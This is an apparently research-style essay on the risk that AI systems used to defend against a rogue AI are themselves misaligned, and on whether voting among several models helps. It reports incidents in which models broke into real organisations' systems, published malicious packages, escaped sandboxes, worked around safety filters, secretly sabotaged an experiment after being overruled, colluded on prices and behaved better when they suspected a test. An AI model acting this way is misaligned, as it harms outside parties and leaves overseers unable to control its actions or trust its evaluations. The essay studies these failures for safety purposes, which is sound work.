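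Repairs have come much more slowly. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had repaired 75. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. In November, the security company VulnCheck wrote in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that only 217 of Anthropic's 37,966 reported findings were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September, but just 15 fixes.

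These counts probably miss some repairs, because developers do not always announce them. Some of the findings were of little use. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck knew of only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had exploited. Defenders may have fixed the others before attackers could exploit them, or most of the flaws may never have been worth much to an attacker.

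Repairs went faster where the people who found the flaws also controlled the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic reports that its business customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The main obstacle in open-source software is that people, many of them volunteers, have to check each report and write each repair. Defenders could remove this obstacle by letting AI write and install repairs without review. But The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, and a disloyal model could introduce them on purpose. Defenders therefore get much of the benefit of more capable AI only if they are willing to delegate more to it.

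### Would weaker AI be enough?

Defenders who choose a less capable AI because they understand it better could miss most of the flaws that a more capable one would find. When Anthropic repeated its 45-agent search with Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, the agents found 41 flaws instead of 266. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

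Other defensive jobs may depend less on having the best model. The open-weight GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face, and Opus 4.7 to patch thousands of flaws. Counts of flaws also don't translate directly into chances of survival, because fixing the easiest 41 flaws might stop a careless attacker without hindering a brilliant one.

Open-weight models generally lag behind the best closed ones, which helps defenders who can use closed models against an attacker built from an open one. But defenders who insist on a model they can inspect and run on their own machines would have to accept the same lag, and a rogue AI that escaped from a leading developer would start well ahead of them.

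Restrictions can also make a strong model a weak defender. Anthropic offers vetted security teams several levels of access to its models. In a test described by The Hacker News, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked 46 of 50 tasks from a cyber benchmark at the level meant for defensive work. At the next level, which also permits authorised practice attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. The lower level is supposed to prevent attacks, so a blocked task is not necessarily a failure of defence. But if defenders need an attacker's skills, as the symmetry thesis holds, the safeguards block some work that defenders will have to do.

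The expected-value model shows how much capability is worth giving up for loyalty. In the worked case, strong defenders of doubtful loyalty leave 28 catastrophes in 1,000 futures. People survive 50% of attacks alone and 90% with a strong, loyal defender. A weaker defender that was certain to be loyal would do as well as the strong defenders of doubtful loyalty if people survived 72% of attacks with its help, which is a little over half of the improvement in survival that a strong, loyal defender provides. If the weaker defender only halved the chance of misalignment, it would have to provide about three-quarters of that improvement.

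A weaker defender must keep more of the gain when the attacker is stronger. If people alone would survive only 10% of attacks, even a perfectly loyal weaker defender would have to keep 78% of the gain. Weaker AI defenders are therefore most attractive when people need the least help.

AI may be most useful for defense before any attack. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but, given the precautions people have taken, cannot overpower humanity. He is not sure it exists. AI that useful may already be too dangerous, or progress may be so fast that people pass through the sweet spot before they can benefit. They may also fail to get the AI to perform as well as it can. Better precautions would widen the sweet spot, and AI can help build them while people still have time to check its work.

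## How likely is it that an AI defender is misaligned, and can anyone tell?

In the worked case, defenders had a 5% chance of being misaligned if no attack came and a 20% chance if one did. Nobody has measured either probability. Developers measure how often their models misbehave, and the latest models do so less often than those of mid-2026. Those rates are useful, but they still leave a lot of room for disagreement about q.

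### Hidden goals and bad situations

A defender might have a stable goal of its own and hide it by behaving well as long as misbehavior would be noticed. Or it might have no such goal and work honestly nearly all the time, but do harm in certain situations, such as when it cannot finish a task by permitted means. OpenAI's agents in July fit the second description.

A hidden goal is the more obvious danger. A defender with one would have good reason to do excellent work, since that would earn it more access. Its record would look just like a loyal system's until it had a good enough opportunity to pursue that goal.

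An attack by a rogue AI could easily trigger context-dependent misalignment in a defender. The task would be very hard, time would be short, and the defender might have orders to break into other computers. Anderson warns that a safety argument fails in this case if it relies on evidence that current models have no coherent goals that persist across situations. Such evidence does not rule out a large group of agents suddenly defecting when they all meet the same trigger.

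Nearly every current model acts against its principals' wishes in some situation, so a literal definition of "misaligned" covers nearly all of them. Under that broad definition, q would be close to 100%, but k, the chance that misaligned defenders defect during an attack, would be small because most of these flaws are minor. A narrower definition, which counts only flaws serious enough to make defection a real possibility, is more useful. It lowers q and raises k. Either definition works if people use it consistently, but combining the low q from the narrow definition with the low k from the broad one would badly understate the danger.

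### What developers and outsiders have measured

Serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary work. Anthropic monitors its models when its own staff use them. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report published with the model in September, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It did this to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception in this monitoring.

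Models misbehave more often when testers tempt them. Many tests take place in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from everything outside it. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files beyond it, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. The next version, Mythos 5.2, seems to be better behaved. In November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic found it escaped less often in controlled tests.

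Even rare escapes would matter in a defender that works for weeks. If it took 3% of its opportunities to escape, independently each time, it would have about an even chance of escaping at least once in 23 opportunities.

The most worrying results come from hacking exercises. In September, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which its models broke into the systems of real organisations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

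The investigators re-ran Mythos 5 from points midway through this incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the setting was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, although the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might be causing real harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

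The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience after deliberately giving Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer.

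Anthropic reasonably believes this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack and its usual safeguards are on. But a defender hunting a rogue AI would have such instructions, and its operators might have to switch off the safeguards for it to work. The hacking exercises are therefore a better guide to a defender's behaviour than the 0.01% figure from office work.

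Developers mostly design their own tests, which makes the misalignment rates they report hard to compare. OpenAI's measured rate fell more than a hundredfold when it ran a model in the public ChatGPT setting. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling data. These case studies show that such failures are possible but can't establish how common they are.

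The security company Gray Swan runs the same scenarios on models from several developers to measure how often an attacker can take over an agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads. A rogue AI would certainly try this on its opponents, and a defender that can be talked into changing sides is misaligned by the definition used here, whatever goals it started with. According to Anthropic's system card, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. They succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

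In a test of Fable 5.1 on coding tasks, a stronger automated attacker that had been trained on the test scenarios succeeded in 57% of its attempts, or 13% with an extra layer of protection. Without the extra layer, all of its successes were against an older model that was easier to fool, not Fable 5.1. A safety filter had detected hacking-related content in those requests and passed them to the older model.

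### Why a low rate does not give a low q

Mythos 5 looked fine in alignment tests before its release. In June, Anthropic described its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. By September, Anthropic had built tests based on the incidents, and Mythos 5 was the most prone of all the models tested to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. The model had not changed since June, but Anthropic had learned from the incidents what to test for.

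Models also increasingly recognise tests. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It was not necessarily sure, and a model that suspects a test may behave no differently. But if it does behave differently, a good result is much weaker evidence that the model is aligned.

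Suppose a defender has a 20% chance of being misaligned, a test exposes 90% of misaligned models that don't recognise it as a test, and aligned models always pass. If no model recognises the test, passing it reduces the chance of misalignment from 20% to about 2%. If misaligned models recognise it 96% of the time and behave well whenever they do, passing reduces the chance only to about 19%.

Repeating the test with new scenarios would help. If each scenario had an independent chance of fooling the model, 50 passes would lower the chance that it is misaligned to about 4%. That is probably too optimistic, because the scenarios that fool a model may be those where a misaligned model has little to gain by misbehaving.

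XenoSpectrum reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. If training is the cause, q has fallen, but if awareness is, q may have hardly changed.

Anthropic has some evidence for its side. Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced this tendency on a test the model had not trained on. The results of Anthropic's rebuilt hacking exercise are harder to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm in that exercise only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This is less reassuring because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated the same thing while attacking real systems.

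An attack by a rogue AI would also be unlike anything in the tests. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. Its main automated audit still covers few tasks that involve many agents or run for a very long time. A defender might face all of these conditions at once. Even a defender's ordinary mistakes could be serious. In one of the four incidents, Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records.

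Developers also can't be sure of a defender by checking how it was trained. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered from the model's behaviour that some exercises had accidentally rewarded it for guessing credentials, and that related cheating had spread to tasks outside those exercises. Anthropic removed the exercises from future training.

Training data might also cause misalignment without looking suspicious. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 partly on text written by other models. Anderson warns that if a model that wrote such text had some exposure to an incident like the July attack, traces of the behaviour may get through even after developers filter the text. Nobody knows how often this happens by accident, but as long as it can, developers cannot certify a defender on the basis of a clean screening result.

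### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, so they do not have to rely entirely on what it writes or does. Their methods could in principle expose a hidden goal that never shows in behaviour. So far, they have been more useful for judging how far to trust a test.

When Anthropic audits a model, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that this awareness shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. The paper objects that Anthropic barely estimates what the awareness did. It might have made the model behave better than it would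 in real life, or made it careless because nothing seemed to be at stake.

Researchers can test whether a model's good behaviour depends on suspecting that it is being tested by suppressing the internal signal of that suspicion. When Anthropic did this to Opus 4.7 in the spring, the model became more deceptive, and the increase was sharper than in any earlier generation. This helps in estimating q because it shows that at least some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on that suspicion.

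Interpretability helped less in the investigation of Mythos 5. Anthropic found only weak signs that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state, even though it had the full record of the incident and knew what the model had done. People choosing a defender would not know which goal to look for, and the system would not yet have done anything wrong. With today's tools, they may find a reason to reject a candidate, but finding none would not be good grounds for clearing it.

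### What the experts think

Anthropic is fairly optimistic about its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February found no dangerous coherent goals and only limited context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which came after the first incidents, still rated unknown, severe misalignment that appears across most situations as "very unlikely". For context-dependent misalignment, it claimed only that the expected harm is low. Anthropic also raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the rating stayed at "low" for that model.

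Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 but complains that such ratings ultimately come down to "vibes" after a lot of data has been gathered. Anderson finds Anthropic's view of present risk broadly reasonable, but he thinks Anthropic underestimates failures that spread across many agents, and he expects many of its arguments to stop working as models improve. AISI says more bluntly, "Alignment is not solved".

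None of these people is estimating q. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe, and its rating depends partly on models being too weak to do the worst things and on safeguards catching them when they try. A badly misaligned model could get a "low" rating because it was harmless in practice. If the same model were more capable and had administrator rights over a national network, much of the argument for that rating would no longer apply.

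Carlsmith estimated something closer to q in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He gave a roughly 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce a system that behaves well in training to gain power later, assuming it was goal-directed and sophisticated enough to do so. He wrote this before the 2026 models existed, but the systems he had in mind resemble the defenders people would want against an advanced rogue AI.

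### A range for q

For a defender built with current methods, before an attack provides further evidence, a defensible range for q is about 5% to 50%. This range is based on judgement rather than measurement.

The main argument for the low end is that models have had many opportunities to show hostile goals, and no one has seen them do so. After the incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for signs that a model had reached the internet. It found no case as severe as the four it already knew about. In all four, the model was trying to finish its exercise and did not try to conceal what it had done. But putting q much below 5% requires a lot of trust in the kind of testing that missed the problem with Mythos 5.

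The high end of 50% takes Carlsmith's 25% for hidden goals and assumes that a third of the remaining defenders have a serious flaw that an attack would bring out. That third is a guess. The 30% rate for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 makes it look plausible, but that rate is a share of runs in one exercise, not of models. An estimate much above 50% is hard to reconcile with how often models stop when they have clear evidence that they are causing real harm or lack permission.

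More of the current kind of testing would not narrow the range much. Testers would learn more about context-dependent flaws in situations they have thought of, but little about hidden goals. The defender would also probably be more capable than any model tested so far.

The width of the range for q matters for the decision. With the other inputs from the worked case, delegation is worthwhile if the chance of attack exceeds 3% when q is 5%, or 36% when q is 50%. Even these thresholds assume that q is the same whether or not an attack comes, which is unlikely if the same companies built both sides with similar methods.

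## Do AI systems become misaligned together, and does using several different ones help?

Several AI systems can share a misalignment because they share training data, methods or a base model (the general-purpose model that a developer adapts into a product). This common-cause misalignment makes an attack by a rogue AI stronger evidence that the defenders are misaligned too. It also reduces the benefit of having several defenders check one another. Using several copies of one model hardly helps. Mixing models from different developers is probably worth doing, but it helps far less than it would if the models failed independently.

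### Shared mistakes

Nobody has measured how often models from different developers are seriously misaligned at the same time. Researchers have measured how often models give the same wrong answer, which is easier. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against a third of the time if they had picked at random. In another comparison of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

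Models from the same company agreed more often, but models from different companies could also agree closely. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They had to allow for the fact that good models agree a lot anyway. If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by luck. In its simplest form, the measure that Goel and colleagues built on is

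κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, κ would be 0.5, on a scale where unrelated models score 0 and identical ones score 1. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to include how confident each model was. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that similarity still rose with accuracy.

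Mistakes in the answer keys might explain some of these shared errors. If the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the correct one and the grader will mark them all wrong. Shared errors on exam questions are also very different from shared disloyalty, since two models can have the same misconception about chemistry without both being willing to turn on their principals. But developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, which could give them similar dispositions as well as similar misconceptions.

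Shared mistakes also matter when one AI checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A defender that monitors another may therefore be least useful on tasks where both are weak.

Adding more models does not necessarily catch the attacks that the others miss. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% does not measure shared error alone. Still, if one model misclassifies an attack as harmless, the other 19 might too.

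### How a trait passes between models

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pick up a trait from another through training data that never mentions the trait. They called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often began to name owls as its favourite animal.

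Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction such as "you love owls" shifts a model's internal activity in a direction that the student learns from the teacher's text. Part of that direction is specific to the model, so the same shift much less reliably helps a different model predict the text.

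Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they used LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model, and largely disappeared when they changed the model's standing instructions between training and testing.

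In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that LoRA is responsible. They trained students on about 26,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student with the smallest possible LoRA add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained student. But other techniques that restrain how far a model changes also strengthened the effect. More data did too, although full retraining needed orders of magnitude more than a small add-on did. They also found weak transfer between different base models.

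Their evidence is the more worrying for defence, because large developers have plenty of data and models now write much of it. These experiments involved a harmless trait, a love of cats, and don't show that an intention to defect would spread as easily. They do suggest that people choosing defenders should consider more than which company sells each product. If two companies adapt the same base model, and one trains its version on text from the other's, both products might carry a trait that neither company can see in its data.

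### Copies of one model

Copies of a model differ only in their instructions and what they have seen so far. Anthropic's August study of agent groups shows how little their behavior can vary. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop where agents were given no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

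Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it. They settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment. Agents that shared a system of limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and not all of them will be Claude models. That is reasonable for agents in different offices, but in an emergency an organisation might well start hundreds of copies of its best defender with the same instructions and assign them all to the same attack.

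Keeping the copies apart would not make them independent. Anthropic also had agents act as competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began fixing prices almost immediately. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

In a more serious case, tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July led to real attacks on outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

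AISI was testing the agents separately, but one of them left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. The Hugging Face swarm had coordinated through a service inside OpenAI, whereas these agents needed only the public internet.

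The incident is weak evidence about how often this happens. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its limits. The nine runs in which Mythos 5 misbehaved are also not independent signs of its character, since most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort and others built on what that agent had left behind.

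Anderson describes two ways for a large group of agents to become misaligned at once. Bad ideas can spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment, such as a popular website or a company's code, can trigger misalignment in all the agents that encounter it. Isolating defenders from one another would stop ideas from spreading but wouldn't protect against a shared trigger. A rogue AI could plant the trigger itself, and if it had a copy of the defenders' model, it could test triggers on it until it found one that worked.

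### Are other developers' models different enough?

The evidence on whether AI systems become misaligned together is mixed. Lynch and colleagues put 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory where the model had objected to an experiment but its team had decided to go ahead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took a covert action once. The other ten models, including another Gemini model, took no covert action in 200 runs.

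Open disobedience was far more common. Each of the 12 models blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs. Almost any other model would therefore have been a useful check on Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret sabotage, but much less useful against open interference. The researchers found this scenario partly by experimenting on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the other models may have similar weaknesses that a different scenario would reveal.

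AISI's researchers later recreated their July test as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked people in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would cause real harm. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other providers produced similar results. Switching to another developer's model may therefore make a failure less frequent without removing its cause.

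### Three defenders and a vote

Suppose people use three defenders, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned, and follow the majority. If the defenders are independent, the chance that at least two are misaligned is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The chance that all three are misaligned is 0.1%.

Now suppose half of each defender's 10% risk comes from a shared cause. There is a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that makes all three misaligned. Without that flaw, each still has about a 5.3% chance of being misaligned independently, which keeps its total risk at 10%. A majority is now misaligned 5.8% of the time, and all three are misaligned 5.0% of the time. The vote still improves on the 10% risk of relying on one defender, but the risk that all three are misaligned is 50 times higher than it would be if they were independent.

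Adding defenders can reduce only the separate part of the risk. Even a thousand of them would leave the 5% untouched.

The vote helps least during an attack, because an attack is evidence of the shared flaw. In the earlier worked example, attacks occurred in about 31% of the futures where alignment methods had a hidden flaw and 7% of the others. If the same rates apply here, an attack raises the chance of the shared flaw from 5% to 19%, while the absence of an attack lowers it to just under 4%.

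| | One defender misaligned | Majority of three misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Attack | 23% | 20% |

Voting roughly halves the risk when there is no attack but removes only about an eighth of it during one. It can still be worthwhile: if a misaligned majority behaves as a single misaligned defender would, and the other inputs are those of the worked case, the break-even threat falls from about 6% to 3%. Most of that improvement comes from reducing the danger that defenders pose when there is no attack.

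These figures assume that the attacker and the defenders could share the flaw. If an unrelated developer's carelessness caused the attack, the attack is weaker evidence that the defenders are flawed, and the vote is more reliable.

### What programmers learned from voting

Engineers have tried for decades to make software reliable in this way. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system runs every version and follows the majority. The idea comes from hardware, where spare components help because they usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this benefit does not automatically carry over to software, which fails because of faults in its design. Misalignment is also a fault in how people made the system, so every copy has it from the start.

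Knight and Leveson tested the idea in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work, then ran every version on a million simulated cases.

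Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 130. On two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent at the 99% confidence level.

Several programmers made the same mistakes without talking to one another. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the possible orders of the points. In the preliminary analysis, all the shared mistakes involved both universities, and the programmer with the most real-time experience made several of them.

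Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already developed a model that explains how this can happen. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everybody. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, the chance that two independently written versions both fail, averaged over all inputs, is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

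The first term on the right is the figure you get by assuming independence. The second is the variation in difficulty between inputs, which can only add to the risk. Suppose versions fail on 1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two versions fail together once in 10,000 inputs. If 2% of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail and the rest cause no failures, the average is still 1%, but two versions fail together once in 200 inputs.

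A majority vote is more likely to fail than a single version on an input that more than half of all versions fail on. The same would be true in a situation where most AI models misbehave, and a rogue AI would have good reason to create such a situation.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, they had found few identical faults.

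Nearly five years later, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that a NASA group that included one of the critics had used a method close to the one the critics preferred and had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

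Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument in this exchange, but they never claimed that voting was useless. In their experiment, the average version failed on 0.07% of cases and the average group of three on 0.004%, a reduction by a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600. Grouping NASA's versions in threes reduced failures by a factor of about 30. These are large benefits for ordinary software, but it would be a mistake to expect as much from AI defenders. Most versions had a fresh chance to get each missile case right, but a hidden goal shared by AI defenders could affect every decision that matters.

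The method is attracting interest again because AI has removed its main cost. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with having language models write many versions of a program. But if one model writes them all, the "teams" have even more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did.

### When some of the voters lie

The calculations so far assume that everyone can see how each defender voted. But a misaligned defender could tell its colleagues different things, which could lead even the loyal ones to follow different plans. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed this problem in 1982 through a story about Byzantine generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, even if some of the others are traitors. If the commander is loyal, that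 plan must be the commander's. Systems that can do this are called Byzantine fault tolerant.

Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will agree on a plan if one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, Anna and Ben. Anna is ordered to attack, but Ben tells her he was ordered to retreat. Either Ben is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Anna can't tell which. She has to attack, because Ben may be the liar, in which case the commander is loyal and she must obey him.

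But suppose the commander really did send two different orders. Ben is in the same position as Anna: he has been ordered to retreat, and Anna reports that she was ordered to attack. By the same reasoning, he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, so the traitor succeeds.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another which order they received, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and share the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

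In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. A group of only 3f could be split into three blocs of f, each acting as one general in the impossible case above. Unforgeable signatures remove this requirement. With them, Ben could not invent an order, and the lieutenants could expose a commander who signed two different orders by comparing them. AI defenders could sign their messages too, but a signature proves only who sent a message, not that the sender is loyal.

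The weak point for AI defence is the assumption that there are no more than f traitors. The proof depends on this assumption but gives no way to check it. The next table covers groups without signatures under the earlier assumptions, with each defender misaligned 10% of the time.

| Defenders | Traitors the group can tolerate | Chance of more, if independent | Chance of more, with a 5% shared cause |
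|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 33 | Almost 0 | 5.0% |

A large enough group of defenders is almost perfectly safe if each defects independently. But if they defect because of a shared flaw, going from ten defenders to a hundred adds almost no safety, because all 100 defect when the flaw is present, rather than just 34.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness. The protocol ensures that loyal generals act together, but they may all attack the wrong city. Computers that keep copies of a bank's records can check whether they have processed the same payments in the same order, but defenders have to judge whether a strange program is an attack. Convincing false evidence could lead all of them, loyal and disloyal, to the same wrong answer.

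Anthropic's experiments show how AI agents cope with both difficulties. In one, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Four is also the smallest number of generals that could tolerate a traitor. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while weaker Sonnet models fell to 62%. Having ordinary software compare the reports would be safer than relying on a defender to think of it.

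Anthropic also had groups of four agents discuss a decision and then vote. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and facts that only individual agents knew pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups can fail this way even when every agent is loyal. In a defence run by such a group, the only agent that noticed an intruder might be outvoted.

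### Getting more from a mixed defence

Whether using several defenders helps depends on what each can do alone. If any one of three defenders could wreck the network by itself, using three would increase the danger. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 27% if they are independent and 19% with the shared cause, compared with 10% for a single defender.

Requiring all three defenders to approve an action lowers the risk of a harmful approval to 0.1% or 5.0%. But it also lets a single misaligned defender block a necessary action, a risk that is again 27% or 19%. Unanimity therefore makes sense for actions that people cannot undo, such as wiping a server. One defender should be enough to raise an alarm.

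People can also try to reduce the shared part of the risk. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the designs different. For AI defenders, this would mean using different base models and alignment methods, and training each defender on text that was not written by the other defenders or related models.

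Superficial differences between AI systems are unlikely to be enough to prevent them from failing together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent their programs from failing together. Giving three copies of a model different instructions, or buying one base model from three suppliers, seems like a similarly minor difference. Goel and colleagues' early analysis suggests that even a different model architecture may not be enough.

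Using a more varied set of models may mean accepting less capable ones, since the most accurate models tend to make the most similar mistakes. A weaker model could still be useful for a narrow job, such as checking whether another defender has exceeded its permissions. Fixed rules in ordinary software and approval by a person differ from an AI defender even more than another model does. They have their own weaknesses, but they would not inherit a trait hidden in a model's training data.

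Developers could help by publishing how often models fail in the same situations, as well as how often each one fails. Two defenders that each misbehave in 10% of test situations are a good pair only if those situations are different. Testing can make models more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar problem in ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. If every AI developer trains its models to pass the same alignment tests, the models may all be left with the flaws those tests miss.

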